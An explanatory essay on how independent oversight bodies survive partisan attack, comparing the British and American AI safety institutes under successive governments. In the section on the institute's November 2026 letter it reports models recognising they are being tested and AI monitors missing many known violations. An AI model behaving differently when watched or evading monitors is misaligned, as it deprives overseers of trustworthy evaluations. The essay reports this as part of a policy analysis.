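# How independent AI oversight bodies can survive partisan attack and changes of government

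## What independent oversight bodies are and how they are attacked

An independent oversight body is a public body that checks, measures or decides something without taking orders from the government of the day. Examples include election commissions, central banks, budget offices and many regulators of energy, telecoms or financial markets. Independent regulators once existed mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how they have become common almost everywhere since the 1990s. Since 2023, some governments have also set up bodies that test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence. All these bodies have to keep working after an election brings in people who distrusted them in opposition, and they need the respect of those who have just lost.

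### Why governments create them

One reason for independence is conflict of interest, since people running for office should not also run the election. In *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy* (2020), the legal scholar Mark Tushnet uses this kind of conflict to justify a whole class of constitutional bodies. In 1949, B. R. Ambedkar told India's Constituent Assembly that the executive should not control the election machinery. Other members warned that if the president appointed the election commissioners, the prime minister would in effect choose them. According to the Supreme Court Observer, a dispute about executive influence over India's Election Commission was before the Supreme Court in 2026.

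Politicians are also tempted by short-term gains, above all with money, because spending before an election wins votes and is paid for afterwards. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) reports that in Hungary between 2000 and 2006 the electoral cycle drove the budget more than the state of the economy did, and that the deficit reached nearly 10% of national output in 2006, an election year. The paper also explains why central banks and budget offices have such different powers. A central bank has one main goal, stable prices, so a parliament can let it set interest rates. Taxing and spending serve many goals at once, and an elected government cannot hand those decisions to officials. A budget office therefore only publishes its calculations, and relies on public opinion and financial markets to make politicians listen.

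The remaining reason is expertise. In three days, Hungary's budget watchdog once costed some 300 of the 1,400 amendments that members of parliament had proposed to a budget bill, and found that most broke the rule against adding to the deficit. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) similarly argues that, at regulators of prices and service quality, technical staff whom politicians cannot pressure are better placed to set a price that reflects costs. The reasons overlap. Where the state owns a power company, for example, a minister who set electricity prices would face both a conflict of interest and a hard technical problem.

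### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence means the protections written in law. Gilardi measured it by how long an agency's head serves, who appoints the head, the grounds for dismissal, whether politicians can overturn the agency's decisions, and who controls its money and staff. In American usage, independence depends only on the rules for dismissal. The law firm Paul, Weiss defines an "independent" federal agency as one whose principal officers the president may not remove for political reasons. Lawyers call this rule removal for cause, as opposed to removal at will, because a head can be dismissed only for stated faults, such as neglect of duty.

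Actual independence is how far the body decides and publishes without political direction in practice. The evidence for it is how often people move between the agency and politics, how partisan the nominations are, and how much ministers shape the budget. The same questions apply to a regulator's ties with the industry it oversees. Capture is control of a body by those it should be checking, whether a party, a government or an industry, so a regulator that ministers leave alone can still be captured by its industry.

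A regulator's legal independence is a poor guide to its independence in practice. Maggetti scored 16 European regulators on both and found a link too weak to distinguish from chance. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than in law, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to prove that legal protection is useless, but they do show that a body's independence cannot be judged from its statute alone. The OECD likewise observes that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than a separate one.

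Election specialists take a similar view. The Global Network for Securing Electoral Integrity's *Guidelines for Safeguarding Election Management Body Independence* (2024) list financial, personnel, functional and behavioural independence alongside the institutional independence that laws usually establish. For example, an election commission that has to borrow staff from a ministry is vulnerable even if its founding act guarantees its independence.

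### What it means for a body to survive

Survival also needs a careful definition, because an organisation can continue to exist after losing its mandate, the task and powers that the law gives it. It can also keep its mandate but lose its legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that it has the right to do its job even when they dislike a result.

Hungary's Fiscal Council kept its name but lost its original function. Parliament created the council by law in November 2008 and unanimously elected its three members to single nine-year terms, long enough to span two elections. The council had its own staff, forecast the public finances and estimated the cost of bills. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority. That November the council judged the new government's medium-term projections grossly optimistic, and by the end of the year it had lost its funding and staff. The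 remaining council consisted of an unpaid, part-time chair, the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office, and its only task was to give a broad opinion on the budget bill. A sitting member of parliament loyal to the majority had just taken over the audit office. Kopits, who lists these changes, chaired the original council and is not a neutral witness to the government's motives, but the changes were made in law.

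American election officials had the opposite experience after 2020. They kept their offices and powers, and the courts overwhelmingly rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud. But *Democracy's Frontline Defenders* (Buril and Shein, 2022) notes that doubt about the result remained widespread among Trump's supporters.

### The forms of attack

The research project Varieties of Democracy counted 25 countries where election administration became less independent in the decade before 2022, according to Buril and Shein. Other kinds of oversight bodies are targets too, and governments and their opponents have nine main ways to hurt them.

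- Abolition. President Hugo Chávez closed Venezuela's Congressional Budget Office in 2000, after three years of operation.
- Dismissal of heads. President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause in March 2025.
- Packing, or filling posts with loyalists. Venezuela's ruling party did this to the National Electoral Council, and in 2017 the council's own technology supplier said that someone had manipulated the count by at least a million votes.
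- Leaving seats empty. The US Federal Election Commission fell below its minimum of four commissioners on 1 May 2025 and was still idle a year later.
- Cutting funds. Governments in Canada and Sweden cut their fiscal watchdogs' budgets, or threatened to, after critical assessments.
- Narrowing the mandate. Hungary's Fiscal Council lost the job of forecasting and could no longer comment on any bill but the budget.
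- Stopping publication. A government can forbid a report or hold back the data behind it, and Canada's government was slow to share data with its Parliamentary Budget Officer.
- Closer control. A British law of 2022 gave ministers a power over the Electoral Commission that, by the count of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, took the country from the top 15 in the world for the autonomy of its electoral body to 49th.
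- Campaigns to discredit. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro invited foreign diplomats to the presidential palace in 2022 to hear doubts about the country's voting machines.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the firing of Slaughter was lawful, ending a 91-year-old precedent that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies at will (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The court made one exception, for the central bank. It let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in her post while she contests her own dismissal (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026).

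Leaving seats empty is a quieter form of attack because it requires no repeal or dismissal. Garrett's (2025) report for Congress explains that without four commissioners, the Federal Election Commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, although the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that audits and fines have also stalled. Trump named nobody for more than nine months, then nominated two Republicans in February 2026 to join the two remaining Democrats. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), a group of senators objected that the president had not acted on the candidate the Democratic leader had put forward months earlier. In April, the Federal Election Commission (2026) told a court that it lacked the authority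 to argue the merits of a case against it.

Almost every independent oversight body depends on politicians for money, so politicians can also use its budget to put pressure on it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions* reports that election commissions in Kenya and South Africa have faced funding shortfalls or cuts over several electoral cycles. The OECD finds that politicians can control a regulator more easily when its budget is set every year than when it runs for several years.

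### Why winners and losers attack differently

A party that has just won controls the budget and the appointments, and usually a majority in the legislature, so it can use almost any method on the list. It wants to be rid of a constraint or a critic, and often suspects that the body is loyal to the last government. Kopits saw both motives in Hungary in 2010. Some winners instead attack the institution above the body. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele and his allies replaced the top judges of the highest court, the new judges reinterpreted the constitution to let Bukele run again, and the electoral tribunal had no choice but to comply. Much of this is slow and dull and seldom makes the news. Buril and Shein think election officials are more likely to lose these low-profile fights than public ones, because officials who have lost independence and resources have also lost the means of fighting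 back.

The losing side has none of these powers, but it can make public accusations, go to court and bring supporters onto the streets. A claim of fraud explains the defeat and keeps supporters together, and some of those who make it sincerely believe that the election commission is working for their opponents. After Kenya's presidential election of August 2022, allies of the defeated Raila Odinga stormed the national tallying centre and injured election officials. In the United States, Reuters identified 102 threats of violence against election officials and their families in eight contested states. Evidence can at least partly answer an accusation. When Prabowo Subianto alleged massive fraud in Indonesia's 2014 election, the commission released scans of the tallies from more than 500,000 polling stations, and Prabowo conceded after losing in court.

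The same politician can be both an office-holder and a defeated candidate. An office-holder who fears defeat may start making accusations before the vote, as Bolsonaro did. A defeated candidate may also win a later election, as Prabowo did in Indonesia in 2024 and Trump did in the same year. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and dismissed Slaughter within ten weeks. An oversight body that prevails in a dispute with a defeated candidate may therefore later have that person in charge of its appointments.

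Parties also object less to a power once they hold it. In opposition, Labour condemned ministers' power over the British Electoral Commission. More than a year after Labour took office, Spotlight on Corruption's *Democracy in Danger* (September 2025) was still calling for that power to be removed, arguing that a future government with autocratic tendencies could use it to distort the electoral rules.

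Abolition and dismissal are on the list above whoever carries them out, but they can be either attack or repair, depending on what the body was doing and what replaces it. Péter Magyar came to power in Hungary in 2026 with a majority large enough to change the constitution, and set out to dismantle the institutional foundations of Orbán's system and restore the rule of law, according to OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026). Within weeks, parliament began considering the abolition of the Sovereignty Protection Office, which was created under Orbán, and Magyar dismissed the head of the state control office, as Pester Lloyd reported in *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen* (2026).

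### The three kinds of AI oversight body

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its main job is to test new types of model before and after release. The US AI Safety Institute, founded soon after, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. UK AISI has no regulatory powers (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*), and the British and American institutes at first relied on voluntary commitments by the companies. Such an institute can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or hold back one that fails a test.

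An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, impose conditions or stop a release. Among the early institutes, the closest to a regulator was the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* suggests that an office that enforces rules against companies may find it harder to win their trust as a tester. Britain has no equivalent regulator for the most powerful models. Labour promised binding rules for their developers in its 2024 manifesto but had not legislated for them by October 2026, according to the House of Commons briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Ministers gained a power in 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used it.

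None of these public bodies began with much formal independence. UK AISI began inside the British technology ministry, the American institute inside the federal standards agency, and the AI Office inside a department of the European Commission. A minister can redirect an institute that has no statute of its own without first winning a vote in parliament.

An AI auditor is an organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's models or safety claims. State audit offices, which exist in more than 150 countries, have a legal duty to inspect public bodies. A private AI auditor has no inspection powers of its own and sees only what the developer must show it under a contract or a law that requires audits. It can refuse to endorse a claim and, if the terms of access allow, publish its reasons. A new government cannot dismiss the auditor's head or cut its budget, which the government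 does not fund. The auditor is more vulnerable to its client, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it.

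## The American and British AI institutes under successive governments

Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes within months of each other, with much the same job and without a dedicated law for either. Three years later, the British institute briefs the prime minister and publishes its findings, while the American one has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports. Two cases cannot prove much about oversight in general, but any theory of why such bodies survive ought to explain why two institutes that began so alike ended up so different.

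### Two similar beginnings

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), wrote the foreword to its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The introduction emphasizes AI's potential benefits for growth, health and public services, and mentions a new national supercomputer. The institute was therefore part of a plan to benefit from AI from the start, which probably made it easier for a later government with the same hopes to keep it.

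The British institute also had support in Parliament before its first change of government. On 28 May 2024, five weeks before a general election, the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the House of Commons asked the next government to keep helping the institute recruit. Research Professional News reported that the committee praised its "impressive and growing" team. The committee's one "major concern" was that the institute could not get access to developers' future models.

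President Joe Biden's administration placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, as Garance Burke of the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

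### Two new governments, two new names

Labour won the British election of July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Both new governments kept the institute they inherited and removed "safety" from its name within about a year of taking office.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not cover freedom of speech or bias, and other parts of the department would deal with bias. He had also instructed the institute to test models wherever they came from and had launched a team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office,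 and none of these changes needed a vote in Parliament.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the research group AI Now, criticised the new direction. The group took the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI, and warned that the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security. Kyle's letter kept one of the British institute's original concerns, warning in its last paragraphs that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute raised this again in its 2026 letter to the prime minister.

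The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. As part of that effort, an executive order asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review but did not require testing.

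A new name is weak evidence of an attack. Kyle narrowed the British institute's subject but gave it more work within that subject. The American name change suggested a shift away from the risks the institute was founded to study, but the renamed centre continued to test models and publish results for some time afterwards.

### The American centre loses its head and its voice

The centre suffered more serious damage in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and officials confirmed the departure on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

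In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Publication was the centre's main source of influence, so the end of the reports weakened it more than the change of name had. OpenAI, a company the centre might test, also thought it too weak, and by August had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

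By November the centre had its second new name under Trump, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still work there, told Burke that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

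The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the claim about informal reporting rests on two unnamed people, but the missing director and reports are matters of public record. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Checking whether they keep to it would be a natural task for the centre, but two months later the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

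### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress has been friendlier to the centre than these events suggest. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with support from both parties. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026.

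Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured more money but did not want the question to delay the bill. When the committee finished, the amount was still undecided and the full House had yet to vote. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

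The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Within months the administration had given it a different name, which it could do freely because the office exists only by executive decision. A law would stop the executive from abolishing the centre or changing its basic tasks on its own. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader package that combines a legal basis for the centre with a ban on many state AI laws. The larger deal could help the centre gain that legal basis, but a dispute over state laws could also prevent it.

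### The British institute moves to the centre of government

British ministers have shown little interest in establishing their institute in law. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant it statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention any new powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords a similar answer in October, when a member asked about binding regulatory functions. In the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister described the institute's research as advice that the government takes very seriously.

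Pressure for a law on the most powerful AI models grew in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents had attacked government websites in several countries. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop such models in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but faces no outright ban.

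Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department, the same month. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved responsibility for the institute, for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce and a post of prime ministerial adviser on AI. The institute ended up closer to the prime minister after a reorganisation that could easily have shrunk or abolished it.

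On 24 October, ahead of the budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say over how many years. The £500 million in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) covers AI testing, but also cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

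The same Treasury package includes a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which the government's own institute tests. The credits give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and no law prevents them from pressuring the testers, though this does not mean the institute has been captured.

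The institute has been less attentive to Parliament than to ministers. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date during a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He sent a copy of the complaint to Narayan. If the committee cannot get a meeting, it is unlikely to notice if a minister starts to suppress the institute's work.

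### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November, the institute showed how much access it had to the prime minister. In the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him about companies that use AI to build their next AI models. The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of senior members of parliament, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

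In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI was already speeding up AI development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI might come to build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they gave their main conclusion. They believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

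A German blog gives a fuller account of the evidence, mixed with its author's own opinions. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the directors combined the institute's tests with figures from inside the companies:

- OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year.
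- On Anthropic's internal platform, where some 30,000 agents work at once, an automated monitor flags about 100,000 logs. People read about 50 of them.
- In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this.
- When the same model had the job of checking another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

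Burnham went further than the directors, telling the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are the prime minister's own comment between the two quotations. The AI Security Institute's longer explanation, *Technical primer*, came out the same day and is also more cautious than Burnham. It notes that people still set the research priorities and that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

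The letter quickly became part of government policy. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and announced that the institute would publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting. The prime minister also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and credited Sunak with creating a "global asset", which was unusually open praise for an opponent's institution.

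All this is good evidence that the institute has influence. It is weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because Burnham asked it to publish the letter and its warning supported a plan the prime minister had announced in September. It remains unknown whether the institute could publish something that embarrassed the government.

### The two institutes compared

| | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (UK AISI) |
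|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | No statute; no government plan for one |
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times as much, with £120 million more promised in October 2026 |
| Staff | A small body with recent departures | A strong technical team, in the view of a Commons committee in 2024 |
| Leadership | One director fired and one resigned in 2026; an acting head since | Two directors in post |
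| Publication | Reports had stopped by August 2026 | Continues |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, including some models before release |

ABC News's comparison of the budgets implies that Britain was spending roughly $80 million a year. If the British government spreads the additional £120 million over four years, the yearly increase alone will be at least three times the American centre's yearly allocation. Obernolte's $100 million would have given the centre a larger budget than its British counterpart had before the increase.

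The British institute's access to models has improved somewhat since the committee's complaint in 2024. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. But the next speaker pointed out that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from everyone who was not an American citizen. If such an order also covered foreign testers, the institute could suddenly lose its access, even if the British government and Anthropic objected.

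The companies can also limit what outsiders learn. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. According to ai-monitor, the institute warned in its letter that companies now use their most capable models internally for months before any public tester sees them. Pre-release access is worth less if the important work has already happened inside the company.

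### Why their fortunes diverged

The difference has several possible political explanations. Law alone cannot explain it, because no statute protected either institute. The Supreme Court's June 2026 rulings on independent agencies do not explain it either, because the American centre had always been an ordinary part of the Commerce Department.

One explanation is that Trump wanted to be rid of the American institute because Biden had created it. This fits the 2025 renaming quite well but fits the events of 2026 badly, because by then the administration had remade the centre to its own taste. In April it fired a director it had just hired, and the centre already had the name Trump's officials had chosen when its reports stopped that summer. Labour also kept the British institute, though it was just as closely tied to Sunak.

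Support from both parties seems insufficient to explain why the British institute fared better than the American centre. The British institute had a cross-party endorsement before the election, and Burnham could praise it without reopening an old fight. But one party founded it and the other adopted it later, so the agreement may be a result of the institute's success as much as a cause. In the United States, a committee of Republicans and Democrats voted unanimously for the centre in June, but by August it had no permanent director and was not regularly publishing reports. Because the executive controls the centre's appointments and publications, agreement among legislators does little to help it.

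Money mattered less. An institute with $10 million a year will struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and losing one or two experts can end a line of work. Both Babin and Obernolte thought $10 million was too little. But a small budget does not explain why an administration would fire a director within days or leave a finished report unreleased, since releasing it costs almost nothing. Governments also give more money to bodies they value, so Britain's larger budget is partly a sign of political support.

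British officials normally stay in their posts when the government changes, whereas an American president replaces the senior officials of most agencies. This may partly explain why the British institute kept its expertise through a change of party, a new prime minister and the break-up of its department. However, the custom protects staff more than their tasks, as Kyle showed when he changed the institute's mandate with an instruction. It also hasn't been seriously tested, because no British government has yet tried to silence the institute.

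The institute's usefulness to ministers explains more of the British record. Kyle wanted a body that could inform policy on security threats, ministers cited its early access to models as proof that they took the risks seriously, and Burnham needed a respected technical voice for the G20. Each had a reason to protect the institute and let it speak publicly. The American administration had less use for public warnings while it was loosening oversight, but the request for informal reports to the White House suggests that it still wanted the centre's tests. A government can value an institute's findings and prefer to keep them to itself, so a useful institute may survive but stop publishing.

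In 2026 both institutes also moved closer to the head of government. The British government announced the move, named the responsible department and later added money. The American arrangement was informal and became public only because former officials talked to a reporter. Moving closer did not by itself silence the British institute, but in the American case outsiders cannot tell who gives the orders or what happens to the results.

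The simplest explanation for why the two institutes fared differently may be that the new governments wanted different things. Labour came to power promising binding AI rules, while Trump came to power wanting fewer rules. An institute that studies the dangers of AI suited Labour's programme but fit awkwardly with Trump's. If this is right, the British institute has survived mainly because the new government agreed with its purpose, and its survival is less encouraging for other oversight bodies than the comparison first suggests.

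### The change of government that Britain has not yet had

The British institute has been through only one change of governing party, from the government that founded it to one that approved of it. When Burnham took over in 2026, Labour stayed in power. A harder test would be a government that had campaigned against AI regulation, or one whose favourite AI company had just failed the institute's evaluations.

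The opposition parties' recent statements give little idea of how they would treat the institute in government. In July 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, warned that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). Her argument was about regulation, energy costs and capital markets, so the institute, which has no regulatory powers, is not an obvious target. A Conservative government might even prefer it to the separate AI regulator that a Commons committee has proposed. The Liberal Democrats published their own AI paper in 2026, and in May their spokesperson called in the Commons for a strategy of digital sovereignty and an integrated approach to AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither party's statements commit it to keeping the institute or leaving it free to publish.

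## The case for protection by law

Peter Kyle changed the British AI institute's mandate with an instruction, and Congress held no vote before the American centre stopped releasing its reports. Supporters of legal protection argue that every oversight body will eventually annoy a government, and that some government will undo any arrangement it can undo with a memo. A law can force ministers to introduce a bill, find a majority and defend the change in public, perhaps for months. Supporters expect many ministers to decide that silencing a critic is not worth the trouble.

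It is less obvious why politicians would pass such a law, since it takes power away from them. Economists have answered that politicians know they will be tempted to misuse the power, and political scientists that they fear what their opponents would do with it.

### The temptation to break a promise

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that a government can make a sincere promise and later have good reason to break it. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build houses there. But once there are houses, the sensible policy is to protect them, and people build because they foresee this.

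Robert Barro and David Gordon analyzed the same problem for inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Unexpected inflation briefly lifts the economy, because workers have already agreed to wages that are now worth less, and firms hire more of them. When people expect the inflation, it does harm without providing this benefit.

Suppose, for example, that a government promises zero inflation. It gains 10 points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses points equal to the square of the inflation rate. If inflation is *p* percent and people expected *e* percent, the government's score is 10(*p* − *e*) − *p*².

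| People expect | Government delivers | Effect of surprise | Cost of inflation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | +50 | 25 | +25 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| 5% | 0% | −50 | 0 | −50 |

If people believe the promise, the government does best to break it and deliver 5%, since 4% or 6% would each score only 24. But workers and firms can work this out, so they expect 5% from the start. The government then delivers 5% because keeping its promise would cause a slump. It scores −25, but would have scored 0 if it had made a promise it could not break.

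Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), was to give the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation twice as much weight as the public does would choose 2.5%. People would expect that rate, and the score would improve from −25 to −6.25. Rogoff also warned against appointing a banker so opposed to inflation that they would do too little to help the economy through a sudden shock.

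The appointment works only if the government cannot easily reverse it. Once people have signed contracts expecting 2.5% inflation, the government could raise its score from −6.25 to 0 by firing the banker and raising inflation to 5%. If nothing deters the government from doing this, people will expect it, and inflation will return to 5%. The law need not make dismissal impossible, but it must ensure that the resulting delay, lost votes or defeats in court would outweigh the 6.25-point gain.

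Barro and Gordon found that a government may keep its word even without a law if it cares enough about being believed in future. A government that expects to lose office in three months has much less reason to care.

The idea is much older than the models. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts its American history in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on the attempted dismissal of Lisa Cook. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank under private directors to put money creation outside its own control. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton wanted a national bank that could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He added that the mere suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit, most of all in a crisis.

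The argument applies to any body whose work is useful only if people trust it in advance. A government may sincerely promise that its AI testers will publish whatever they find, then break that promise when a company it favours fails a test a month before an election. Outsiders who expect this will also doubt the results when a company passes. The argument fits election commissions less well, because a government that wants to rig the count may never have meant its promise.

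### Insurance against the next government

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe argued that rivalry between parties leads them to protect agencies by law. A party that creates an agency knows that its opponents may one day run it, so it writes the agency's procedures and protections for its staff into law. These rules also bind the party itself and make the agency slower. Moe concluded that American agencies are often badly designed for their jobs because their founders worried so much about what opponents might do with them.

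Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies similar reasoning to constitutional courts and calls it insurance. Parties that write a constitution without knowing who will win the next election want a court strong enough to protect them if they lose. Ginsburg compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea, and found that courts began with more power where no single party dominated.

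A party should want this insurance when it expects to lose more from a rival's control of an agency than it would gain from its own. Suppose the governing party gains 10 points from controlling an agency and the other party loses 10, while a protected agency is worth nothing to either. A party with an 80% chance of staying in power expects to gain 6 points from leaving the agency unprotected. A party with a 30% chance expects to lose 4, so it should protect the agency. The size of the possible loss also matters. If a rival could use an election commission to stay in power for good, a party might lose 40 points instead of 10, and even one with an 80% chance of staying in power would gain nothing by leaving the commission unprotected.

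Rui de Figueiredo argued in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), however, that two parties expecting to take regular turns in office may both prefer to leave agencies unprotected, so that each gets its way when it governs. The party most likely to lock in its policies is a weak one that has unexpectedly won and does not expect another chance soon.

The insurance theory therefore predicts protection when the governing party expects to lose, or when nobody can predict who will win and defeat would be dangerous. It predicts no protection from a dominant party, or from a party that has just won and believes its opponents' appointees run the body. It also predicts little protection for bodies their founders do not value much.

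The AI institutes fit the theory only loosely, and it explains who should want legal protection better than who gets it. Sunak's and Biden's parties both lost an election within about a year of founding their institutes, yet neither had put its institute into law. They may not have valued the institutes enough, or they may have lacked the time or the votes.

Legal protection also gives a party little insurance if the next government can cancel it, as Orbán's government did with Hungary's Fiscal Council. And the official it protects is not always a neutral expert. In a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recalls that William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925, chosen apparently more for party loyalty than for expertise. President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey after the Democrats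 won the election of 1932, and Humphrey's side invoked a law that protected partisans and experts alike.

### Which attack each legal tool blocks

Long, staggered terms make it slower for a president to pack an oversight body with allies. The Federal Reserve's board has seven members who serve 14-year terms. If those terms end at even intervals, one seat opens every two years, and a president who waited for them to expire would need two full terms to appoint a majority. Early departures speed this up. Lisa Cook, for example, joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. Staggered terms don't keep seats filled, but a rule that members stay until their successors arrive helps, unless the members resign.

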